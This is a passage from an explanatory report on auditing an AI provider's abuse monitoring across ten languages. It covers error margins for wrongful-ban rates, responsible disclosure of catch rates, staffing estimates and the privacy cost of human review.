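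The published report should give each rate with its sample size, its margin of error and the share of cases on which reviewers disagreed. Suppose wrongful bans make up 5% of the sample in the best of ten languages and 9% in the worst. With margins of error, the ranges are 3.7% to 6.7% and 7.2% to 11.2%, which don't overlap. But if all ten languages had the same true rate of about 7%, chance would still produce a gap of four points or more between the best and worst about one time in 20. So the finding would justify a second sample in the worst language before anyone announced that the provider discriminates.

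The team should leave thresholds out of its published report. It should also combine any group of only a few dozen accounts with another, since a reader might recognise the people in it. It should report catch rates to the provider first and allow a few months for repairs, because criminals could use a list of languages with weak monitoring to avoid being caught.

The table estimates the work and the privacy cost, at ten minutes per reading or per pair of prompts.

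| Step | Work in each language | Staff time for ten languages | Accounts that people read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count every stage | Database queries | A few weeks | None |
| Review bans again | 1,000 accounts, two readers each | 3,300 hours | 10,000 |
| Search unflagged accounts | 2,000 accounts, one reader each | 3,300 hours | 20,000 |
| Paired prompts | 1,000 pairs, except in English | 1,500 hours | None |

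Four people could run the audit in about a year, though in practice the provider would need part-time readers of each language. The loss of privacy is harder to justify, because strangers would read some of the conversations of more than 20,000 people who did nothing wrong. The team could reduce the harm by removing names, showing readers only the most concerning conversations, and deleting the files afterwards. If the provider only wanted to know about wrongful bans, the team could also skip the search of unflagged accounts, which causes most of the intrusion, but the provider would then learn nothing about the violators it misses.
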